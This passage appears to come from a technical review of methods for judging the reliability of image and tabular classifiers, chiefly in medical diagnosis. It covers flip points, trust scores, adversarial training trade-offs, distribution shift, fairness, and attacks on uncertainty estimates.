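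One of their networks predicted whether credit card customers would miss their next payment, with an accuracy of 81.8%. It predicted that a 24-year-old woman with a $20,000 credit limit and a current bill of $3,913 would default. The closest flip point changed three features:

- her credit limit, from $20,000 to $20,536
- her payment in the previous month, from nothing to $3,752
- her payment two months earlier, from $689 to $17,213.

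When only the current bill could change, the network kept predicting default until the bill reached −$2,310,000. The exact amount probably means little, because it is so far from any real bill. The useful finding is that the network still predicted default when the bill was zero, although a customer who owes nothing can't default on that bill. The training data contained no such cases, and the network hadn't learned this. The accuracy figure didn't reveal the error.

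Inspecting the decision boundary can also reveal an effect that barely shows in the predicted probabilities. A network that predicted income gave a 25-year-old Black man a probability of 0.9989 of earning no more than $50,000, and changing his recorded race altered this by at most 0.0007. Race had a clearer effect when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary held his education at 11th grade and looked for the closest flip point. The search changed his job, marital status and hours too, but his age had to rise to 41.9 if he was Black and only 32.4 if he was Asian. When his education could change as well, the difference almost disappeared. An effect can be hard to see in a probability so close to 1, so a developer who checked only the probabilities could have concluded that race hardly mattered.

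Auditors can look for such patterns across a whole group by comparing the directions from many cases to their closest flip points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of the customers under 35 from the credit card training data, and age became the third most influential feature in changing the new network's predictions. They then added flip points that differed from real customers in age to the training data, gave each flip point the original customer's label, and retrained the network. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 80.9%. A developer with few mammograms from young women could try the same approach, though extra training data can also change a model in unintended ways.

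*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) describes a network that classified 569 breast masses as benign or malignant using 30 measurements of cells. It reports that the distance to the closest flip point reliably identified predictions that might be wrong, whereas the softmax score didn't. For one malignant mass, the closest flip point differed from the mass mainly in how much the cells varied in texture and in the irregularity of their outlines. A pathologist could judge whether a diagnosis should depend on those measurements.

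Decision boundaries are harder to inspect for images. The smallest change that alters a mammogram model's answer is usually a faint pattern across thousands of pixels. This pattern shows that the model is fragile, but it doesn't provide a reason for the answer that a radiologist could assess.

### Sampling and plotting around a case

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, classify many copies of an image with random noise added, as in randomised smoothing, instead of searching for the worst change. The image's persistence is the largest noise standard deviation, σ, up to which at least 70% of the copies keep the original label. Scher and Trügler, whose real-world robustness measure was described earlier, instead fix the disturbance and report the probability that the label stays the same.

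Persistence and margin can give very different impressions of the same case. In the linear mammogram model, adding noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel adds noise with the same standard deviation to the logit. The woman's image keeps its label with probability Φ(0.5/σ), which falls to 70% when σ is about 0.95. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation equal to most of the brightness range to change the label of 30% of the copies, even though the image's margin is only 0.005 per pixel.

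Bell and colleagues compared the average persistence of ordinary images with that of images altered to fool the same network.

| Images | Network | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One layer, strongly regularised | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Digits | Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Digits | Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Goldfinches | AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
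| Goldfinches | VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the larger networks, the altered images lost their labels under much less noise than ordinary ones. The altered images seem to lie in thin regions of the wrong class, surrounded by other classes. In the simplest network, the altered digits were more stable than real ones because the attack had to change them so much. A hospital would therefore need to set a new persistence threshold for each model. The experiment compared ordinary images with attacked ones, not correct predictions with ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show whether low persistence would identify the mammograms that a model misreads.

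Plotting the region around a case shows more detail. A developer chooses two directions, changes the image by different amounts in each, runs the model on every combination and colours the grid by label. The border between the colours is a slice of the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used the one-dimensional version, plotting their network's output along straight lines between images. Most lines crossed the boundary at most once, but some crossed it several times. Of the lines between pairs of correctly classified ships, 11% left the "ship" region and came back. A method that assumes a flat boundary would be misleading there.

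A plot of the decision boundary depends heavily on which directions the developer chooses. For the linear mammogram model, a plot that includes the gradient's direction would show the boundary at a distance of 0.5. Along a typical random direction, the boundary is about 50 away, because only about a hundredth of any movement is in the gradient's direction. A plot of two random directions could therefore show a large, safe-looking area around an image that an attacker could push across the boundary with a small change.

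### Comparing a case with its neighbours

Other methods compare the new case with labelled cases instead of searching for the boundary. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a trust score. The method first removes the most isolated training cases from each class, since these may be outliers. It then divides the new case's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the class the model predicted. A score below 1 means that the case is closer to another class than to the predicted one. For example, if the model labels a mammogram "no cancer", but the image is 6 units from the nearest remaining healthy image and 3 from the nearest remaining cancer image, its trust score is 3/6 = 0.5.

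Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the available data, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that a prediction with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier will misclassify some ambiguous cases.

In the experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence when cases had a small or moderate number of features. Data with many features, such as images, were harder. Measuring distance with a deep network's later layers instead of the raw inputs generally helped, but it makes the check less independent of the model. If the network has learned to rely on the background of an X-ray, images with similar backgrounds will count as neighbours.

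*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines information about a case's neighbours with the classifier's own output. On credit card data, this generally lowered the scores of misclassified customers, most strongly when there were many similar customers for comparison.

In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) separate two criteria that the trust score combines. The density principle requires the new case to resemble the training data, and the local fit principle requires the model to have been accurate on the most similar training cases. A prediction counts as reliable only if it meets both.

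The density score is 1 − mₓ/m, where m is the number of features and mₓ is the number on which the new case falls outside the range in the training data. A patient with 3 of 20 measurements out of range scores 0.85. The score is quick to compute and doesn't require storing every patient's record, but it doesn't account for combinations of features. An age of 5 and a weight of 90 kg might both be within range even if no patient in the training data had both.

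Nicora and colleagues tested the principles on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained it only on men and then used it on 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. The table compares their method with a standard uncertainty score.

| Method | Patients rated reliable | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,166 | 477 (15.1%) |
| Uncertainty score | 2,139 | 129 (6.0%) |
| Density and local fit | 1,424 | 0 |

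The method made no errors among the 1,424 patients it rated reliable, but these were only 45% of all patients, compared with 68% for the uncertainty score. A stricter uncertainty threshold would probably have removed some of the 129 errors too. The published counts also omit 10 missed deaths from both the reliable and the unreliable group. If all 10 belonged in the reliable group, its error rate would be 0.7%.

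The model performed poorly, predicting only 31 of the 478 deaths. The method rated the model's predictions reliable for 1,424 patients, of whom only 8 died, so it mostly picked out people who were very likely to survive. The training data contained no women, yet the method rated predictions reliable almost as often for women (44%) as for men (47%). Women's intensive care measurements may be similar enough to men's to fall within the same ranges. This kind of check can't detect that a group is missing from the training data unless the group's recorded features look different.

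*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) also measures distance, but between sets of output probabilities. It averages the outputs for correct predictions of each class and refers a case to a person if its output is too far from that average. This can help with ten classes, but with only "cancer" and "no cancer", one probability determines the other, so the distance contains no more information than the confidence score.

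### Missed defects on a production line

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use adversarial changes to find errors made by networks that inspect photographs of electrical components for surface defects. They aim to flag defective parts that a network has passed as sound.

The method compares two kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM marks the regions of a photograph that support a particular label, such as "defect" or "no defect". FullGrad marks the regions that the network responds to, whichever label they support. The overlap between two maps is the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. The method computes

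Δ = overlap(FullGrad, "defect" map) − overlap(FullGrad, "no defect" map)

and flags the part if Δ is above 0.2. If the network has passed a scratched part, FullGrad and the "defect" map should both mark the scratch. With overlaps of 0.6 and 0.1, Δ would be 0.5 and the part would go to a person. On a sound part there is no scratch for the maps to agree on.

Some defects are too faint to produce this pattern. Dong, Jiang and colleagues therefore alter every photograph in two small steps, each chosen to raise the network's score for "defect", and then recompute the heatmaps. An attacker would use the same kind of step to change the label, but here it strengthens any trace of a defect that the network has detected.

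They tested the method on 1,004 photographs, 110 of which showed defects. The table covers only the parts that each network had passed.

| Network | Check | Missed defects flagged | Sound parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence below 95% | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| Standard | Heatmaps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| Standard | Heatmaps after adversarial steps | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |
| With attention | Heatmaps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 |
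| With attention | Heatmaps after adversarial steps | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 |

The second network has an added attention component, which gives more weight to some regions of the image. The method found all 14 defects that this network had missed, but it also flagged 72% of the sound parts. Randomly flagging 72% of the parts that the network had passed would have found about 10 of the 14. A breast screening programme that had to recheck 72% of healthy women's exams would save little reading time.

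The heatmaps alone gave a better balance, finding 10 of the 19 missed defects on the standard network while flagging 7% of the sound parts. But they compare less favourably with the confidence check than Dong, Jiang and colleagues suggest. About 13% of the parts each check flagged were defective (2 of 15 for confidence and 10 of 74 for the heatmaps). The confidence check found fewer defects partly because its threshold flagged fewer parts. A fair test would raise that threshold until the confidence check also flagged 74 parts.

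### Distance and diagnosis

A margin depends on how the developer measures distance, and pixel distance can be a poor guide to clinical difference. The invisible change of one grey level across a 100 by 100 image, described earlier, had an L2 norm of 0.39. Erasing a 3 by 3 pixel speck of calcium that is brighter than its surroundings by a tenth of the brightness range has a norm of only 0.3, although the speck might be the only sign of cancer. A good model's answer should sometimes change in response to such a small difference, so a small margin isn't always a defect, and a large one could mean that the model ignores the speck.

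*Learning Robust Representations for Medical Diagnosis* (Paschali, 2021) measures the distance to the boundary along a path of transformations, such as rotating or stretching an image, instead of adding up changes to pixels. These transformations are closer to what happens in a clinic. The method suits a scan taken at an unusual angle, but it wouldn't measure the loss of a calcium speck.

A one-unit change in blood pressure means something quite different from a one-unit change in body temperature, so clinical measurements need to be scaled before they can be compared. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave the choice of scale to people who know the data. They also warn about features that depend on each other. If a search lowers only a patient's weight and leaves the body mass index unchanged, it produces a patient who can't exist. On one credit dataset, three largely redundant features were the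 most influential in changing the network's predictions. A similar network without them was more accurate, at 72.9% compared with 70.8%.

Even with a sensible measure of distance, a case can lie far from the boundary and still be misclassified. On that credit dataset, the misclassified applicants were fairly close to the boundary, while the correctly classified ones could be close or far, so a large margin was reassuring. But an attacker can deliberately move an image deep into the wrong class, and a network that has learned to recognise Covid by the background of an X-ray may place a healthy patient's X-ray with that background deep inside the "Covid" region. That image would have a large margin and high persistence. Its nearest neighbours could be X-rays of Covid patients with the same background, so its trust score might be high too. To find the error, a hospital would need labelled X-rays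 from another source or a radiologist who looked at the lungs.

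## Whether resistance to attack improves ordinary reliability

A hospital could retrain the Covid model adversarially, instead of looking for X-rays from another source, and hope that it stops using the background. Experiments with this approach have had both successes and failures. Success would support requiring resistance to attack in every decision support system, while failure would mean that resistance is a separate security property.

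### A study of over 500 models

In 2023, Corso and colleagues divided reliability into five properties and examined whether the properties are correlated. They scored 521 image classifiers on each property. Of these, 234 came from earlier research, and they trained the other 287 themselves. Each classifier performed one of three tasks: identifying 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, identifying 62 kinds of land use in satellite images, or detecting the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes.

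| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Share of ordinary test images that the model gets right |
| Accuracy under shift | Accuracy on shifted images divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 − (average expected calibration error)/0.5 |
| Detecting inputs outside the domain | AUC for telling ordinary images from foreign ones, averaged over four detection methods |

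Two of the three shifts were real, such as images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and the third was a set of mild artificial corruptions. AutoAttack generated the attacks, with an L∞ limit of 3/255. The calibration score averages the calibration error over ordinary and shifted images and divides it by 0.5, because a two-label model that is always certain and right half the time has an error of 0.5. On the cancer task, where every model was at least 70% accurate, Corso and colleagues rescaled ordinary accuracy so that 70% scored 0 and 100% scored 1.

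Suppose an animal classifier is right on 90% of ordinary images, on 81%, 72% and 85.5% under the three shifts, and on 18% under attack. Its first three scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.20. An average calibration error of 0.05 gives a fourth score of 0.90, and an AUC of 0.80 gives a fifth of 0.80. The overall score is 0.74.

Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy can give a less accurate model a higher robustness score even when it does no better under attack. If two models are both right on 45% of attacked images, but one is right on 90% of ordinary images and the other on 60%, their robustness scores are 0.50 and 0.75.

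To look for links between the properties, Corso and colleagues grouped the models by training method and subtracted each group's average scores from its models' scores. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in one score explained by a linear relationship with another, and most values were below 0.2. Accuracy under shift and calibration rose together on all three tasks, while ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relationship, which the division described above could partly explain. They concluded that choosing a model for one property doesn't determine how it performs on the others.

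This is good evidence against assuming that a robust model is reliable in other ways, but it doesn't show that the properties are unrelated. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is not negligible. Each robustness score was measured on only 128 attacked images, so the accuracy under attack had a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points. Noise like this makes real relationships look weaker. Because the calculation removed the average effect of each training method, it also can't show what adversarial training does.

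Corso and colleagues found that adversarial training was the only method that consistently produced high resistance to attack. It greatly increased resistance on the animal and land-use tasks but had little effect on the cancer task, where the models already resisted attack fairly well. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly. Some models also did worse under distribution shift on the animal task, but there was no consistent effect on the other two.

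Ordinary augmentation, which trains a model on randomly transformed images, improved the other properties more. Corso and colleagues tested RandAugment, which applies random transformations one after another, and AugMix, which layers several simple ones and trains the model to answer consistently. The best models trained this way had overall scores about 0.08 higher than the best ordinary models. Combining several models raised the score by 0.12 on average, and starting from a model trained on a large general dataset raised it by about 0.08.

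On the cancer task, starting from such a model improved the other properties but lowered resistance to attack to well below that of the ordinary models. A hospital that used resistance to attack as a guide to general reliability would have rejected these models, although they did better on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

The overall score is a limited measure of ordinary reliability. It weights its five components equally, so a model could gain the same 0.08 by raising only its adversarial robustness score by 0.4. A hospital that expects no attacks would give adversarial robustness little weight, and Corso and colleagues say the weights should depend on the application. They also set no threshold for a reliable model, used a single attack budget, and drew two of their three tasks from outside medicine. They chose many training settings at random, so a method that did badly might have done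 better with more careful tuning.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy model that may explain the small loss of ordinary accuracy. In a mammogram version of the model, one feature is a visible shadow, recorded as +1 or −1, which matches the diagnosis for 95% of women. The other features are 10,000 pixels, each with a value that varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.03 for women with cancer and −0.03 for women without it.

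The sign of one pixel matches the diagnosis only 51% of the time, but the sign of the mean of all 10,000 pixels matches it 99.9% of the time. The mean has a standard deviation of 0.01 and, for a woman with cancer, is centred on 0.03, three standard deviations above zero. Ordinary training would therefore favour the pixels over the shadow.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can lower every pixel of that woman's image by 0.06, which moves the centre from 0.03 to −0.03. After this change, the pixels indicate the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The same budget only lowers the shadow from 1 to 0.94, so a model that uses the shadow alone is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary images, a model must sometimes follow the pixels when they contradict the shadow, and the attacker can exploit this. With these numbers, any model that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary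 images is at most 19% accurate under the attack.

The trade-off depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. If the limit were only 0.01, the centre would fall to 0.02 and the pixels would still give the right answer 97.7% of the time. A model that used them could then be more accurate than one that relied on the shadow alone, even under attack.

It also depends on the amount of training data, because a model has to learn from examples which label each pixel indicates. Suppose it sets each pixel's weight to the average of that pixel multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) over the training images. After 1,000 images, the weighted pixels predict the label correctly about 98% of the time. After 100 images, they do so only about 81% of the time, so a model that ignored them and used the shadow would lose no accuracy.

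*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TRADES method, divides the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + share of images classified correctly but within the budget of the decision boundary

TRADES tries to reduce both ordinary errors and errors caused by attacks, but these goals can conflict. Suppose the range of a single measurement is divided into alternating "cancer" and "no cancer" strips, each as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A model that learns every strip makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always move a patient's measurement into the next strip. If the model instead gives every patient the same answer, an attacker can't change it, but it is right only half the time.

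Accuracy and robustness conflict when images of different classes are too similar. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that this trade-off is not fundamental. If every possible image with cancer differs from every image without it by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make, a model could give each image the label of the nearest possible unaltered image. An altered image would still be closer to its own class than to the other, so the model would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The argument proves that such a rule exists, but not that a network could learn it from a limited number of mammograms. Some mammograms are also ambiguous, so the two classes may not be far enough apart for the argument to apply.

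Recent figures are consistent with both sides of the argument. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with different methods on three image datasets. The adversarial training results here are for EDAC, a newer variant than PGD.

| Images | L∞ budget | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
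| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% | 42.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

Digits are easy to tell apart, and making a network resistant to attack barely reduced its accuracy on them, even when the attack could change the images a lot. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell about as much as it did with the PGD training described earlier. People can still recognise these photographs after a change of 8/255, so a rule that is both accurate and robust probably exists, but this network didn't learn it. A larger network with more training data might come closer. None of these images are medical, so a hospital can't use the figures to estimate how much accuracy a mammogram model would lose.

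### Adversarial training under distribution shift

A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy on familiar images if the model did better on unfamiliar ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that, for everyday photographs, resistance to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often gave little or no resistance to natural shifts. Models that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also tended to be more accurate on shifted ones, so a method counted as helping only if it raised accuracy on shifted photographs above what that trend predicted. Corso and colleagues found the same trend on the animal and land-use tasks but not on the cancer task, where ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy at a new hospital much less well.

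*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argued that adversarial training can make a model perform worse under distribution shift by increasing its reliance on spurious features. These features predict the label in the training data but have no necessary connection with it, like the background in the Covid X-rays. According to the summary in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), training against L1 or L2 attacks increased this reliance, and training against L∞ attacks did so when the spurious feature was on a larger scale than the real one.

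Wang and colleagues then worked out when this happens for a linear model with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label. The spurious feature agrees with it in a chosen share of the training data but in only half of the test data. They trained one model on unaltered data, then altered each training input by one adversarial step against that model and trained a second model on the result. They compared the two models' accuracy on the test data to see whether the alterations helped.

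A mammogram example roughly illustrates the mechanism. The core feature is the outline of a tumour, and the spurious feature is a trace of the scanner. Ilyas and colleagues multiply each feature by the label and take the average. Suppose this average is 1.0 for the outline. If the scanner trace has a strength of 2 and agrees with the diagnosis in 70% of training images, its average is 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers both averages by 0.4.

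| Share of training images where scanner and diagnosis agree | Outline, before and after | Scanner trace, before and after | Scanner trace relative to outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| 95% | 1.0 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 1.80 → 2.33 |

The attack weakens the tumour outline and the scanner trace by the same amount, so the weaker feature loses a larger share of its strength. When the scanner trace agrees with the label in 70% of cases, it is the weaker feature, and adversarial training makes the model rely more on the tumour outline. At 95% agreement, the outline is weaker, so the same training makes the model rely even more on the scanner trace.

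Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. L∞ alterations improved test accuracy across a wide range of cases when the spurious correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong if the core feature was easier to learn. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, both L∞ and L2 alterations reduced accuracy. L2 alterations brought no consistent gain in any setting. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the alterations at each step, gave similar results.

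All of this evidence comes from linear models and artificial data with two features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real data. A hospital therefore can't use their analysis to predict what adversarial training would do to its mammogram model. But the analysis explains how careful experiments could reach opposite conclusions, and it suggests that the Covid model is a bad candidate for adversarial training, because its background was both easy to learn and strongly tied to the diagnosis.

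Heinrich and colleagues' work on bird sounds is the most favourable recent experiment. They trained models to identify species from clear recordings of single birds, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, with background noise and several species calling at once. They compared ordinary training with a form of TRADES on two models that shared most of their design. They measured performance by the average precision for each species, averaged over all species, where 1 is perfect.

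| Test recordings | First model, ordinary → adversarial | Second model, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Site with the largest gain | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Site with the best ordinary results | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Average of seven sites | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

The average relative gains were 8% and 10.5%, and only one model at one site got worse, by 0.01. Sites that differed more from the training recordings tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A second version of the training, which attacked the model's internal features instead of its answers, produced smaller average gains but a higher correlation, 0.75. With only seven sites, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

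These gains are real evidence that adversarial training can help under shift, but only weak evidence that resistance to attack causes the improvement. The adversarially trained models had hardly any resistance to strong attacks on their answers. On a scale where 1 means that an attack does no damage, the second model, despite being better at recognising birds in noisy recordings, scored only 0.15 at a budget of 0.01, compared with 0.03 after ordinary training. Both scored close to zero at a budget of 0.05.

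The training also included steps that might help even without attacks, such as making small changes to the model's weights so that its performance depends less on their exact values. The ordinary training used for comparison included none of these steps. Training with the same weight changes, but with random noise instead of attacks, would show how much the attacks contributed. Corso and colleagues got broad gains from ordinary augmentation alone, so this comparison matters to a developer deciding whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

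In Mao and colleagues' tests on corrupted digits, the benefit of robust training depended on the type of corruption. They measured how much of their ordinary accuracy networks kept under 15 kinds of corruption that they had not seen in training, such as added stripes or a drawing reduced to its edges. Certified training generally did better than ordinary training. It also did better than adversarial training on the edge drawings, but worse on the stripes. Neither method helped when the image became brighter, which can change every pixel by more than the perturbation budget.

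### Disturbances in medical images

Tests on medical images have mostly measured ordinary disturbances and attacks separately. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested large medical models on 40 kinds of simulated disturbance. Twelve were general, such as blur, and 28 were specific to a type of scan, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT. The study used no attacks or adversarial training, so its results can't show whether resistance to attack improves ordinary reliability, but they do show how much ordinary reliability can vary for other reasons.

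The way developers adapt a model to a task can affect how well it withstands disturbances. Cui and colleagues took two models that outline structures such as tumours and measured how far disturbances reduced the overlap between the models' outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining all the parameters gave the smallest average drop, 0.025. LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters, gave the largest, 0.048. Most of that gap came from SAM-Med2D. Under general disturbances, its overlap dropped by 0.019 with full retraining and 0.051 with LoRA, while MedSAM's dropped by 0.021 and 0.025.

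The choice of model mattered even more for answering questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model, was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on disturbed ones. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, which made it more accurate than Gemini on disturbed images. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points. A hospital that compared these models only on clean images could easily choose one that performs poorly on disturbed images.

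Cui and colleagues also found that nine of the 15 disturbances that damaged the outlines most were specific to medical imaging. Many of these, such as metal streaks, change pixels by more than a small budget allows, but developers can simulate them and train on them directly. Training on simulated blur restored most of the performance of Makino and colleagues' mammogram networks on blurred soft-tissue lesions, without adversarial training.

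### Unequal effects on patients

Even if adversarial training improves average accuracy, it can make a model less accurate for some patients. In the scanner example with 95% agreement, the patients at risk are the 5% whose scanner and diagnosis don't match the usual pattern. A model that depends more on the scanner will misdiagnose more of them. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% for the majority and falls from 80% to 60% for this minority. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.4%, so a hospital that checked only that figure would approve the change.

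Wang and colleagues guard against this by giving each group's accuracy equal weight in the average. In this example, that average would fall from 85% to 76%. They also cite earlier work, including *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), that found adversarial training could make models less fair. There is little direct evidence on groups of patients, and Corso and colleagues list fairness among the properties their scores leave out.

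Robustness may also be uneven across images. Mao and colleagues took six networks with different kinds of certified training and counted how many could be certified as correct on each of 10,000 handwritten digits, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. All six failed on 452 digits, whereas almost none would have defeated all six if the networks had failed independently. The failures were concentrated in the same difficult images, so a second robust model would often fail where the first did. In breast screening, if the difficult mammograms belonged mostly to women with dense breasts, high average certified accuracy could hide how little protection these women had. To reveal this, a developer would have to report robust accuracy separately for each patient group, with enough images from each to make the figures meaningful.

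## Whether warning signals hold up under attack

An attacker who alters an image can try to change both the model's label and its uncertainty score, because the model computes both from the same pixels. A hospital that can't make its model resist attack therefore may not be able to rely on the score to catch the resulting errors. The score can still help with accidental problems such as blur, which isn't designed to produce a confident answer.

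### Two aims of an attack on uncertainty

An attacker may want to lower a model's uncertainty so that a case it gets wrong passes without review, or raise it so that reviewers get more cases than they can read. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether it has enough data to diagnose a patient. An attacker who raised the uncertainty for every patient would make the hospital order unnecessary tests.

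In the invented referral example described earlier, radiologists took 3.7 hours to read 200 referrals out of 1,000 cases. If an attack caused the system to refer all 1,000, they would need 18.6 hours. Staff would soon notice the extra work, although they might respond by ignoring the flags. They would be much less likely to notice a missing flag.

An attacker can distort a model's confidence without changing its answers. Ledda and colleagues credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first study of such attacks. The attacker in that study makes correct predictions look doubtful and wrong ones look certain, but keeps every label the same so that users won't notice.

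Suppose the invented model still makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but the attacker makes all of them look more certain than 200 of the correct predictions. The 200 referred cases now contain no errors, so the model's error rate on the other 800 is 12.5% instead of 3.75%. Accuracy on all 1,000 cases is 90% with or without the attack, so a test that measured only robust accuracy would not detect the problem.

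This attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Ledda and colleagues study an attacker who doesn't need this knowledge and raises or lowers the model's uncertainty on every input. They know of only one earlier study that proposed defences, including retraining the model on inputs altered to disturb its confidence. They ask whether ordinary adversarial training, which defends the predicted label, also protects the uncertainty estimate.

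### The uncertainty span

Instead of testing each possible aim separately, Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the entropy H of a model's output in either direction. They call this range the uncertainty span:

span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A span of zero would mean the attacker couldn't affect the uncertainty. Entropy is in nats instead of bits because the logarithms are natural. The maximum entropy is 0.69 nats for two labels, 2.30 for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.

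They tested 23 RobustBench classifiers built to resist attack, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, on 8,000 images from each dataset. Each attack took 150 steps, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Mean span (nats) | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
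| CIFAR-10 | Smallest reliable span | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest accuracy under attack | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest span | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 40% |
| ImageNet | Smallest span | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 | 20% |
| ImageNet | Highest accuracy under attack | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.80 | 26% |
| ImageNet | Largest span | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 | 33% |

The table leaves out a CIFAR-10 network with a mean span of only 0.15, because Ledda and colleagues don't trust that figure. The network's design disrupts the gradients that their attacks use, so a different kind of attack might have moved its uncertainty much further.

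Networks that were more accurate under attack tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship was loose. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest span was 11 percentage points more accurate under attack than the one with the smallest. A hospital would therefore have to measure the span directly instead of inferring it from accuracy under attack.

The test of 23 networks included no undefended classifier, so its results don't show how much adversarial training reduces the span. The only direct comparison is between two networks that label every pixel of a photograph, one trained normally and one adversarially. The mean span was 2.64 nats for the normally trained network, close to the maximum of 3.04, and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training probably explains much of this difference, but the two networks also had different designs, and one pair of networks for everyday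 photographs is weak evidence about medical models.

### Why adversarially trained models are less confident

Ledda and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect protection. Let z be the share of women with a particular mammogram who have cancer. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the model to report a probability of exactly z. Let α be the probability that an adversarially trained model reports, and β the most that an attacker can move it in either direction. During training, the attacker lowers the probability to α − β for women who have cancer and raises it to α + β for women who don't. The average loss is

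−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the value that minimises this loss:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

If the true probability of cancer is z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model's predicted probability is α = 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. The formula moves every probability towards 50%, so an adversarially trained model is never more confident than an ordinary model on an unaltered image.

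That result is proved under the model's assumptions. Ledda and colleagues also infer that such a model resists false confidence, because the attacker has to reduce the entropy from a higher starting point. This inference is weaker, because the attacker in the example can still raise the probability from 0.74 to 0.94, above the true 0.9. In general, the attacker can reach z + 2β(1 − z), which is above z whenever the image is at all ambiguous.

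The argument about raising uncertainty has a similar gap. Ledda and colleagues reason that if a model's labels are hard to change, its uncertainty must also be hard to raise, because entropy is highest at the decision boundary. But an attacker who wants to overload reviewers doesn't need to reach the boundary. Lowering the predicted probability of cancer from 0.74 to 0.54 leaves the label as "cancer" and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two labels.

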